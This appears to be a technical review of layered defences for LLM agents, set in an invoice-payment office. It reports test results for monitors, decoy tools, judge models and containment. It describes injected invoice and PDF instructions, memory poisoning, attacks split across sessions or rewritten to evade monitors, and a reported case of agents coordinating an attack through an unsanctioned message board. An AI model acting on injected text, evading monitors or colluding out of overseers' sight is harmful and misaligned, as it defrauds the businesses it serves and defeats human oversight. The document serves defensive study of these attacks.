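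where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *nᵢ* is the number of all moves out of *i*, and *kᵢ* is the number of states that can follow *i*.

For the accounts agent, the unsafe state could be a payment to a supplier whose bank details the agent has just edited. Suppose the records contain three edits, each followed by the end of the session, and the only other possible next step is the unsafe payment. The estimated probability of that payment is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 20%. The 80% chance of staying safe is below the 90% threshold, so the monitor intervenes before the payment. If the records instead contain 20 edits, all harmless, the estimate falls to 1/22, or about 4.5%, and the monitor does not intervene. The company could restore the warning by adding a predicate for whether the new account number came from an email.

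In household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, but completed tasks also fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10.4% of tasks were completed. In simulated driving, the monitor raised false alarms in none of the safe scenarios at *θ* = 0.3, in 75% at 0.5 and in all of them at 0.7. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, although their analysis requires at least 185 for a statistical guarantee. They did not test prompt injection, where a warning may work poorly because the model reading it has already followed the attacker's text.

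### Decoys that no legitimate task would touch

A decoy can expose suspicious behaviour without a detailed model of normal behaviour. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that a honeypot is a system with no production purpose, so any contact with it is suspect. A honeytoken applies the same idea to data, such as a fake password that nobody should use. The accounts office could create a fictitious supplier and investigate any attempt to pay it.

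*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) extends the idea to tools and treats any call to a decoy tool as a confirmed injection, claiming "one hundred percent precision". That claim is too strong, because a model can also call an irrelevant tool by mistake.

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, combine decoys with an ordinary access check. Their system inspects each tool call for three things before the tool runs:

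- Honeytools are three fake tools with names such as `export_all_user_data`. They return only an error.
- Honeytokens are five fake credentials, including an administrator's password. AgentShield searches every call's arguments for them.
- A parameter validator flags account numbers, email domains and web addresses that are not on an approved list.

They tested four models on AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and workspace tasks, with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. Each model faced 512 attack runs:

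| Model | Detected, all attacks | Detected, attacks the agent obeyed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 (90.7%) | 0 of 485 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 (100%) | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | Not tested |

The two detection rates differ because the models ignored most of the attacks. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction makes no suspicious call, so AgentShield has nothing to flag and the attack does no harm. The rate among obeyed attacks is the better measure of how well AgentShield protects an agent, because the rate among all attacks also depends on how often the model resists.

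However, it is unclear what Rassul and Rashid count as obeying. They describe the 129 and 125 attacks as successful, yet report attack success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini (about 51 successes) and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini. The larger counts may include agents that started the attacker's task without finishing it. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 90.7% and 100% figures are weak evidence.

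The decoys also contributed less than the paper's emphasis on deception suggests. On GPT-4o-mini, the honeytools triggered 15 times and the parameter validator 120 times. On Llama, the honeytools never triggered. The honeytokens caught attacks aimed at stealing credentials, but caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents did not browse files. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the validator's list of approved values, which is much like the known-payee list in Kodathala's gateway.

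Rassul and Rashid also tried attacks designed to evade AgentShield, some written with full knowledge of its three checks. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It missed five of 17 on Llama and two of 24 on DeepSeek. It missed the five on Llama because the model put spaces in bank account numbers, which broke an exact match.

An attacker who stays within approved tools and values can avoid all three checks, as in the example of the invoice for unordered chairs. Attackers who run their own agents may also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the signs to look for, compared with 19% without the list. A company should therefore write its own decoys instead of using a product's default names.

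### Ten malicious calls in a million

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It raises nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are true is

(10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09%.

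An analyst would have to check about 1,100 alerts to find one attack. Catching every attack would add only one true alert a day. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine in every million legitimate calls.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks with similar numbers. He also cites research on operators in power stations and factories, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false.

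AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.79%, or 7,900 false alarms in a million tasks. It would take about 300,000 tasks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

### Requiring a second signal or ranking by risk

A company can cut false alerts by requiring several detectors to agree. If each has the same error rates and their errors are independent, the results are:

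| Detectors that must agree | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Real detectors share some false alarms. If a second detector also flagged 20% of the first one's 10,000 false alerts, 2,000 would remain. For example, a new account number and an unusually large payment might both be normal for a new supplier. A better second signal would be one that new suppliers do not trigger, such as a payment that no user requested.

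Ranking uses the strength of each signal and lets analysts start with the riskiest cases. Canale gives each signal a weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

where *s* is its score and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. Each new signal about the same person, device or service raises the risk *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

For example, a new account number scores 0.8 under a rule that fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.67. A payment within an hour of an edit scores 0.6 under a rule that fires five times a day, so its weight is 0.4. Their combined risk is 0.8, above Canale's alert level of 0.7. If the first rule fired 200 times a day, its weight would be only 0.04 and the combined risk 0.42. The risk halves every six hours unless new signals arrive.

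With ten false alarms a day, this method found 49% of simulated attacks, while the behaviour baselines alone found 7%. Suppressing rules that often fired on normal activity raised the detection rate to 63%. Spreading part of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and services raised it to 71%.

Canale acknowledges that these are best cases, because the simulated company logged every system and recorded how its identities were linked. On real login records from a single source, his methods found the attackers only once within the same limit. Recall in the simulation also halved when the company grew tenfold. A language model that reviewed the alerts removed 90% of the false ones, but it dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it examined.

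### Slow attacks and a moving baseline

An attacker can stay below a daily threshold by changing one supplier record a week. A longer window might catch this, but the alert would come after several payments had gone out. Splitting an attack across sessions that look harmless individually also defeats monitors that judge each session separately.

Azarafrooz tested this with 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them from each session alone, the complete log, or a memory of up to 50 messages chosen as the most suspicious. A stronger model then rewrote the sessions that looked harmful on their own until the judge accepted them or six attempts had failed. The rewrites kept concrete details such as file paths and web addresses.

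| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on difficult legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The complete log fitted easily into the model's input, so a larger input limit would not have helped. The model overlooked the few suspicious messages among the many that looked routine. Selecting messages helped, but the rewriter had practised only against the judge that reviewed single sessions. An attacker who practised against the selection method might do better. The test was also small, with 26 attacks and judges from one model family.

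The baseline also has to change over time, because suppliers raise prices and companies replace models. But Axelsson warns that an attacker can train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. If a monitor flags payments more than 20% above last month's average for a supplier, a dishonest supplier can raise its invoices by 15% a month and double them in five months without triggering an alert. The company could also compare each payment with a fixed baseline from a year ago, and add new behaviour to a baseline only after someone has reviewed it. Legitimate growth in payments would then trigger some alerts too.

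### Coordination that looks normal agent by agent

An attacker can spread attempts across so many agents that no single agent looks unusual. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting failure "correlation blindness". In its example, 45 agents receive 100 attack attempts, or about two each. Around 1% of each agent's requests are violations, below the alert threshold of 3%.

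The overall rate across the fleet is also about 1%, so adding up all the requests doesn't reveal the pattern by itself. An analyst can find it by grouping the attempts by sender, because the same 20 user accounts made five attempts each, on five different agents. Similarly, a company that ran a separate invoice agent for each of its offices could group bank-detail changes by the new account number. Eight suppliers moving to the same account would look suspicious, even though one change per office might look routine.

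This grouping requires a shared log that reliably identifies each agent and user, so it depends on the identity controls described earlier. It also requires a record of how agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents may also coordinate without exchanging messages that a monitor can read. All three of Azarafrooz's methods missed the rewritten version of such an attack, and the two that combined sessions also missed the original.

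## How the layers depend on one another

When the invoice agent requests a payment, the policy decision point relies on facts from other layers. Identity controls supply the caller's name, the tool registry supplies the tool's status, and detectors supply anomaly scores. The decision point uses each fact as an attribute, so a mistake in another layer can make a well-written rule produce the wrong decision.

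### What each layer passes on

For the €8,400 payment to the furniture supplier, the decision point might receive these attributes:

| Source | Attribute and value | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Identity controls | Invoice agent, acting for the clerk, up to €10,000 | Exact while the keys are safe |
| Tool registry | `schedule_payment` 1.4, published | Exact if the gateway rechecks the hash |
| Supplier database | Payee verified; bank details changed today | Depends on who can edit the record |
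| Guardrail | Score of 0.35 for hidden instructions in the email | An estimate |
| Anomaly detector | Medium risk: an edit just before a payment | An estimate |

All five layers are necessary because each covers little on its own. For example, Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential for a running program authenticates "the container and not the content".

Scores are more useful in a policy than pass-or-fail verdicts. A guardrail score of 0.35 may be too low to quarantine the email, and a medium risk rating may be too low to suspend the agent, but a review rule could still send the payment to the clerk when both are present. The office could not write that rule if the guardrail returned only "pass".

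Information also flows back from decisions to monitoring. Several refusals after one email can raise the agent's risk level, which makes the next decision stricter. When the clerk approves a new account number, it can be added to both the supplier record and the monitor's baseline. One wrong approval can therefore corrupt two layers, because the attacker's account is then listed as verified in the record and treated as normal by the monitor.

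The monitor also needs complete logs. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites a test in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace an action to its causes.

### The order of checks

The accounts office could arrange its checks like this:

1. A pattern filter and a classifier inspect each email before the agent reads it.
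2. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway verifies the token and signature, then the tool's hash and status.
3. The decision point applies the fixed rules.
4. For payments and edits that the rules allow, a judge model compares the call with the clerk's request, and the anomaly detector scores the sequence of calls.
5. The clerk decides the cases that a review rule refers to her.
6. The payment tool schedules the payment for the next day, and a separate system compares the order with the approved invoice before the bank releases the money.

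Cost is one reason to apply fixed rules before the judge. If check A costs *c*ₐ per call and refuses a share *p*ₐ of calls, and check B costs *c*ᵦ and refuses *p*ᵦ independently, running A first is cheaper when

*c*ₐ/*p*ₐ < *c*ᵦ/*p*ᵦ.

In Son's kernel gateway, the rules took 11 microseconds and the model 358 milliseconds. If the rules refused 1% of calls and the model 5%, dividing each layer's time by its refusal rate would give about 0.001 seconds for the rules and 7 seconds for the model, so the rules should clearly run first. But this order saves only about 3.6 milliseconds per call, because the model still has to check the other 99%. The office saves far more time by using the model only for payments and edits. An ordinary invoice takes three calls, to read the email, look up the supplier and schedule the payment, so checking only the payment cuts the model's work by two-thirds.

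A better reason to apply fixed rules before the judge is that a rule gives the same answer however persuasive the email is. A call that a rule refuses never reaches the judge, which the attacker's text might mislead. The judge can then refuse more calls but can't reverse a rule's refusal.

Whether an action can be undone determines which checks must finish before it runs. A supplier lookup can go ahead while the anomaly detector is still running, as long as the data stays inside the company. An email to an outsider can't be recalled, so every check on it has to finish first. Scheduling payments for the next day gives the company some hours to cancel them.

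Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute also base the choice on consequences. In their 2026 guidance, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

### Three attacks on the full stack

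Suppose the office has all of these controls, ties its tokens to the agents' keys and requires the clerk's approval for every change of bank details. The layers would contribute differently to each of three attacks:

| Layer | Injected change of bank details | Stolen token | Altered payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on incoming email | May quarantine the email | Have no email to inspect | Have no malicious email to inspect |
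| Identity | Accepts the agent's valid token | Rejects a thief who lacks the key | Accepts the agent's valid token |
| Tool governance | Keeps the payment tool from editing records | Limits payments to 50 a day | Withdraws the tool if its hash has changed |
| Access rules | Send the edit to the clerk and delay the payment | Limit payments to verified suppliers | Allow the call, whose arguments are correct |
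| Anomaly detection | Flags the edit | Flags payments that no user requested | Finds the agent's behaviour normal |

The pattern filter is the first layer that can stop the furniture fraud, because it can detect the white text in the email. If it misses the text, the agent requests the injected change and the gateway sends the request to the clerk. If she approves it without checking, rule 4 still blocks payments to the new account for 14 days.

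That delay helps only if someone in the office uses it to phone the supplier, and the monitor's alert about the edit gives them a reason to call. If nobody does, the agent can pay the held invoice two weeks later, when every attribute meets the access rules. The €8,400 is lost only if the filter, the clerk and whoever should have followed up the alert all fail. An invoice with a false account number in plain black type would probably get past the filter, so only the other two would have to fail.

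A thief copies the invoice agent's one-hour token from a log. The thief's calls bypass the agent software, so the guardrails inside it never run. Identity is the first layer that can stop this attack, because the payment server requires a fresh signature, which the thief can't produce without the agent's private key. If the thief has that key, the server treats the thief as the agent.

The access rules still apply if the payment server consults the decision point itself. The thief then can't send money to a new account, but could make 50 payments of €10,000 to real suppliers in a day, a total of €500,000. The company might eventually recover most of that money. But the token also permits reading invoices, and the payment rules do not limit how many the thief copies, which the company could not undo.

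If someone changes the payment tool's code so that it replaces the account number just before sending the order to the bank, tool governance is the first layer that can stop this. The gateway finds that the package's hash has changed and returns the tool to "registered" status, and rule 2 then denies further calls.

If the tool runs on its publisher's machines, the gateway can't check the package. The remaining layers check the agent and its request, both of which are legitimate. All 50 of the day's payments could go to the attacker, compared with one in the furniture fraud. Only the final comparison between the bank order and the invoice, which is outside the five layers, would catch them. Chu's recommended defence against compromised tool servers has a similar gap. It combines hash checks, signed tool definitions, a separate sandbox for each server and an audit log, but does not remove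 the risk of a compromised vendor whose signature is still valid.

Chu gives a general argument for why this kind of blind spot exists. If a control reads only one layer's data and an attack changes only another layer's data, the control receives the same input whether or not the attack happens, so it can't detect it. The argument is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its definitions. Many attacks leave traces in other layers, as the malicious email does when it leads to an edit. The altered tool is more dangerous because its effect appears only in the order to the bank.

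### Separate failures and common causes

Separate failures have to coincide before an attack succeeds. A common cause, such as a stolen administrator password, can defeat several controls at once. If *c* is the chance of a common cause and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances that three controls otherwise fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

Suppose the filter misses 20% of malicious emails, the clerk wrongly approves 5% of edits and the office overlooks 30% of alerts. If these failures are independent, all three would occur in 0.3% of attacks. Adding a 1% chance that a common cause defeats all three layers at once raises the total to 1.3%. Halving the filter's miss rate would then reduce the total only to 1.1%, while eliminating the common cause would bring it back to 0.3%. The rates are invented, but they show why an office should look for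 shared components before it buys another detector.

| Shared component | What can fail with it |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Role rules, approvals, per-user baselines and the names in the log |
| Supplier database | Rules on verified payees and recent changes, and the list of normal account numbers |
| Gateway | Access decisions, tool checks and the record of both |
| Language model | The agent, its judge and the model that reviews alerts |

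A forged identity affects more than the rule on the caller's role. The clerk's approval of a €12,000 payment also depends on authentication, so an attacker who can pose as the clerk can both request the payment and approve it. The monitor compares the attacker's requests with the clerk's usual behaviour, and the log attributes them to her. The rules on payees and recent bank changes still hold because they rely on the supplier database.

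Storing all credentials together creates a similar risk. According to the SANS Institute, an attack on LiteLLM, software that connects programs to language models, succeeded because its credentials were long-lived, gave broad access and were all in one place. A token vault also keeps credentials in one place, so it should issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and run separately from the agents that use it.

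When a policy relies on an attribute inferred by a model, the model's errors can lead to wrong policy decisions. If a rule permits a payment only when a judge model labels it "consistent with the request", a fraudulent payment that the model mislabels also satisfies the rule. Each attribute should therefore be recorded with its source, so that the policy can use inferred attributes to restrict a payment but never to permit it.

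If the judge and the alert reviewer use the same model, the same injected text may deceive both. An update or outage at the provider would also affect both. Chu recommends different model families to stop an attack from spreading between agents, but Yang found that judges from different vendors still missed many of the same harmful actions.

### From an alert to containment

An alert doesn't stop an agent until other systems act on it, which used to be difficult across company systems. According to IT Brief UK, services that relied on a shared login could not pass on security changes after the user logged in, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks.

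*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines event messages for this purpose, including ones for a revoked session and for changes to a credential, token attribute or risk level. The standard covers "robotic users" as well as people. A risk event must give the current level as low, medium or high, and can include the reason. Each receiving service determines its own response, so the payment server might refuse all payments at high risk while the mail server blocks only messages to outsiders.

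Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend containment on four layers at once. For the accounts agent, it could work like this:

1. The identity provider revokes the agent's credentials and sends a session-revoked event to the services it uses, which end its sessions.
2. The network blocks the agent's outgoing traffic.
3. The gateway disables its tools and preserves its current state for investigators.
4. The supplier database restricts its access to data, and all systems record more detail.

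The steps cover one another's gaps. Revoking a session does not erase supplier records the agent has already copied, but blocking the agent's traffic can keep it from sending them out. None of the steps cancels payments already in the bank's queue, so the office also has to stop those.

The signal has to reach every copy of the agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes. Revoking one process's session leaves the rest working, and SPIRE may issue that process a new credential unless an administrator also removes its registration.

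Compatibility is another weakness. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a product to support at least one of three uses: session revocation, credential changes or device compliance. Two products could both meet the profile without supporting the same use, and neither would have to support risk levels. A buyer should therefore ask which events a product sends or accepts.

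Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without human confirmation. This would suit a burst of 400 supplier lookups better than alerts from a weak guardrail. With the 59 false alarms a month from the earlier example of three combined detectors, the agent would stop about three times every working day. An attacker could also trigger the breaker deliberately by sending obviously malicious emails.

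AWS's *Agentic security* therefore recommends a tiered response, in which some behaviour is contained immediately and the rest is left to human judgement. The office could hold a single doubtful payment but suspend the agent only on stronger evidence, such as use of its key from an unknown machine. AWS sells products that detect and respond to such threats. Neither its summary nor the Help Net Security report includes test results for the recommendations.

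### Calls before the token stops working

The payment agent's token expires after five minutes. The number of calls it allows in that time depends on who is using it. If *n* copies of the caller each take *s* seconds per call, they can make about

*N* = *n* × *t*/*s*

calls in *t* seconds. Kodathala measured model calls at 1.1 to 12.5 seconds, and an agent usually needs at least one for each step. A thief's script needs no model, so it might make ten calls a second. For one copy of each:

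| Caller | Before expiry, after 5 minutes | Before revocation, after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a slow model | 24 | 0 |
| Agent with a fast model | 272 | 4 |
| Script with a stolen token and key | 3,000 | 50 |

Revocation within five seconds cuts the number of calls by a factor of about 60, but only if the five seconds include detection, the decision to revoke and delivery of the signal. If the monitor takes two minutes to detect the script, the script can make 1,200 calls before anyone sends a signal. The SANS Institute's description of an AWS-sponsored session promises containment "in seconds, not hours", but gives no measured times.

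Delivery can take longer than detection. Under the draft profile, the identity provider can push events to a service, or the service can poll for them. A service that doesn't specify a method when it sets up the connection has to poll. A payment server that polls once a minute could accept another 600 calls from the script after the revocation, so the office should specify push delivery for payments.

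Limits on each token also reduce the damage. The payment agent's token permits one payment of €8,400 to supplier 117, so the other 2,999 attempts should fail if the server records each use. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. For an agent, the number and value of the actions it could take in that time would be at least as informative.

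### When a layer is unavailable

If the judge model stops responding, the gateway can block the calls the judge would have checked or let them through. Blocking does little harm in the accounts office. At 50 payments in an eight-hour day, a two-hour outage delays about 12, most of which are probably not due for days. Letting the calls through is riskier because an attacker might cause the outage by flooding the judge with requests, then send the fraudulent invoice.

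Rittenhouse and Johnson describe default denial at the point of the tool call as the most important pattern for securing agents. They do not appear to address outages specifically, but the office can apply the same principle to them by writing permit rules that require a recent result from every essential check, just as rule 1 could require the date of the last bank change.

Blocking every call during the outage would be excessive. The agent could still read invoices and prepare payments for the clerk. The choice is harder for an agent that alerts engineers to a power failure, since a blocked message could cause more harm than a false one. Its owner could let it send a fixed message to an approved list without the judge, while keeping all its other tools disabled.

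A failure in the revocation channel is easy to miss because a payment server that receives no events can't tell whether the agent is safe or the connection is broken. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require that the receiver be able to request a test event. The payment server could do this every minute and refuse payments if no reply arrives. Short token lifetimes are a backup, because a five-minute token expires even if the revocation never reaches the server.

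A new anomaly detector also works only partly at first. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning its rules, starting with the riskiest agents. During that period, the office could lower its €10,000 approval limit and rely more on its fixed rules.

### Published defences by layer and time scale

The traces mostly concern attacks that succeed within a day, but an attacker can also plant something for later. Chu reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to 2026 and sorted 15 classes of defence by the part of the system they protect and the time between planting an attack and its effect. Some classes appear in several cells:

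| Part of the system | Within one model call | Within one session | Across sessions | Dormant or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool use | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination between agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside tools, packages and model files | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logging and oversight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

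The last column covers backdoors that stay inactive until triggered and behaviour that drifts without a single malicious input. Seven of the 28 cells are empty. Chu says three of those contain documented attacks, but that number looks too low, because the survey also places several backdoor attacks on the underlying model in a fourth.

A number in the table means that at least one defence is claimed to cover that cell, but the claim may be untested. None of the ten security benchmarks Chu examined tests attacks that span sessions or lie dormant. The only defence listed for tool use across sessions is human review, which becomes less reliable as the number of cases grows. Chu classified the papers without a second person to check, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general decline towards the right of the table for models, tools and packages.

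Chu gives the example of a delayed attack on a support agent that reads a customer's PDF receipt. The receipt contains an instruction, in microscopic text, to remember that this customer's refunds above $500 need no verification. Six weeks later, in another session, the agent retrieves that memory and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session's log looks routine on its own. Chu cites a survey in which fewer than 20% of companies' agent deployments monitored behaviour across sessions.

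The layers could stop this attack if they tracked where the memory came from. The memory store would label the entry as text from a customer's file, and the policy would not allow the agent to skip verification on that basis. A fixed rule that sends every refund above $500 to a person would also work, however long ago the agent read the PDF.

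## Complete layered designs and their test results

Several research teams and Microsoft have published complete layered designs for agents. A company choosing among them needs to know which layers each design contains, which layers apply fixed rules and which depend on a model, and what its developers built and tested. Only three of the six designs below have measured results against attacks.

### The Layered Governance Architecture

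In the Layered Governance Architecture, which Ge (2026) describes in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, four layers handle a tool call:

1. The operating system confines the agent's code to a sandbox.
2. A judge model compares the proposed call with the user's task and answers "allow" or "block".
3. Agents that pass work to one another attach signed tokens with narrow permissions and an expiry time, and software checks the format of the data.
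4. An append-only log records each call, its result and the agent that made it.

The sandbox, tokens and log follow fixed rules, so an attacker's wording can mislead only the judge.

Ge tested the judge layer on 1,081 written-out tool calls, each paired with a task. Of these, 504 were harmless, 457 resulted from injected instructions or poisoned documents, and 120 came from malicious plug-ins. GPT-4o-mini generated the calls in Chinese and translated them into English. The ranges below cover both languages and leave out calls to plug-ins:

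| Judge | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.3–95.8% | 27.5–29.2% | 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8–98.0% | 37.5–37.7% | 0.6–0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0–96.5% | 23.7–34.1% | 2.0–2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2–98.5% | 9.7–20.1% | 0.9–1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0–95.4% | 3.2–12.3% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9–92.6% | 1.9–6.7% | 2.8–3.0 s |

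The judges differ much more in their false alarm rates than in the share of attacks they catch. Llama-3.1-8B blocked almost every attack, but also more than a third of harmless calls, which would make it unusable in an accounts office. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini rechecks only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B flags, and a call is blocked only if both models flag it. This pair blocked 6.7% of harmless calls in English, compared with the 2.9% expected if their false alarms were independent, so the two models share many of their false alarms.

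If one call in 100 were malicious, about two-thirds of the Chinese calls the pair blocked would still be false alarms, as would about seven-eighths of the English ones. The delay is easier to reduce. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 10 tokens instead of 50, the model's median time per Chinese call fell from about 2 seconds to 0.3, and it blocked almost as many attacks.

Malicious plug-ins were harder to detect because they also do what the user asked. For example, a plug-in that summarises documents and sends copies to an outside address makes a call that partly fits the task. GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.0% of malicious plug-in calls in Chinese and 94.2% in machine-translated English. It blocked 82.5% of 40 plug-in attacks written directly in English, so the translation may have made attacks easier to spot.

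The benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the judge. Ge also wrote 30 calls by hand to evade it, and GPT-4o-mini blocked half of them, while Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each blocked 63%. False claims of authority worked best, as they had against Claude Haiku 4.5 in Uppala's tests. Each of the two judges that Ge tried on InjecAgent, an outside benchmark, blocked at least 99 of 100 attacks, but they were given each malicious call without the legitimate work that would normally surround it.

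Ge tested the whole stack by sending 100 of the English calls through all four layers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The stack blocked 48 of 50 attacks and 8 of 50 harmless calls, and the judge made all of these blocks. The test therefore provides no evidence that the other layers stop attacks, though they added only about 18 milliseconds to a median total of 980. The test also left out the plug-in attacks, for which Ge recommends the sandbox.

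### SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, put four layers inside the agent software, where a finding in one layer can change the settings of another. A tool call meets them in this order:

1. **Inform** strips hidden characters and comments from incoming text and searches it for known attack phrases. A model then rewrites suspicious passages to keep the facts and remove the commands.
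2. **Constrain** looks the tool up in a signed registry. It blocks the call if the tool's description no longer matches its signature, if the tool's risk tier is currently off limits, or if the agent's token for that tool has run out. A token lasts 600 seconds or 50 calls.
3. **Verify** gives the call a risk score between 0 and 1, using fixed rules. It allows a call that scores below 0.3 and blocks one that scores 0.7 or more. A judge model decides the cases in between. If the judge is uncertain, it has to decide whether the user's request or an injected instruction caused the call.
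4. **Correct** saves the agent's state every three steps. After a confirmed attack, it restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous tier of tools still available.

The five risk tiers are reading, writing, running code, using the network and destroying data. An agent that loses access to a tier gets it back after five safe actions in a row.

A monitor watches the last 20 actions and calculates

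*v* = (actions that broke a rule or triggered a detection) / (actions in the window).

If *v* exceeds 0.3, which takes seven violations in a full window, the judge checks every call, including those with low risk scores. The monitor reacts to a burst of suspicious activity, but it has no baseline of the agent's normal work. If an edit to supplier 117's bank details passes the other checks, the monitor counts it as a safe action.

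Two of the other controls have limits that matter for payments. SafeHarness's signatures, like those in ETDI, do not detect changes that affect only a tool's code. Restoring a saved state recovers the agent's files and memory, but not money already sent to an attacker.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in three kinds of agent software and simulated all the tools. The attacks put malicious text in the task, tool results, tool descriptions or conversation history, or in several of these at once. These are the attack success rates with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

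| Defence | Single agent | Agent with a critic | Agent that stores learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 38.7% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 45.0% | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| Pattern filter and reasoning audit | 44.8% | 33.9% | 55.3% |
| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 20.2% | 38.0% |

SafeHarness did best in every column, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. With SafeHarness, the single agent gave a meaningful response to 94% of tasks, compared with 95% without a defence. For the agent with a critic, the rate fell from 87% to 78%. The safety instructions alone achieved between 34% and 53% of SafeHarness's improvement, and did better than either filter. A company should therefore compare any new stack with good safety instructions alone, as well as with an unprotected agent.

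Lin and colleagues compared complete defences in these runs and did not switch off individual layers, so the table does not show what each SafeHarness layer contributes. They conclude that the feedback between layers was especially valuable against combined attacks. For the single agent, SafeHarness reduced the success rate of those attacks from 53.5% to 22.5%, but its four layers might have achieved much of that reduction without the feedback. Testing this would require a run with the feedback switched off.

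The rates also may not measure resistance to attackers, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini served both as the judge inside SafeHarness and as the grader of the results, so an unsafe action that it failed to recognise could pass both checks. Second, an agent should refuse most tasks in the full benchmark even when nobody attacks it. Without a defence, the single agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of runs with no attack and 44.6% of runs with malicious tool results. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from better handling of dangerous requests.

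Stored memory remained a weak point. Attacks using false conversation history succeeded against the agent with learned skills in 70.0% of runs without a defence and 54.0% with SafeHarness.

### Stopping the action of a compromised agent

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) switched individual controls on and off in a pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves information. A Validator reviews the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a sandboxed database of 1,000 email records from the former energy company Enron.

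Two fixed checks guard the Executor. The first requires a signed, single-use token tied to the task. The second is a policy oracle, a program that independently determines whether the company's rules permit the action.

Safin and colleagues tried two attacks. In the first, they replaced the Validator with code that forged approvals and held the key for signing tokens. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that the task already had approval. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with each of three random seeds. Each row below therefore covers 72 unsafe and 108 safe runs:

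| Attack | Token and oracle | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Unsafe tasks where the Validator's review failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

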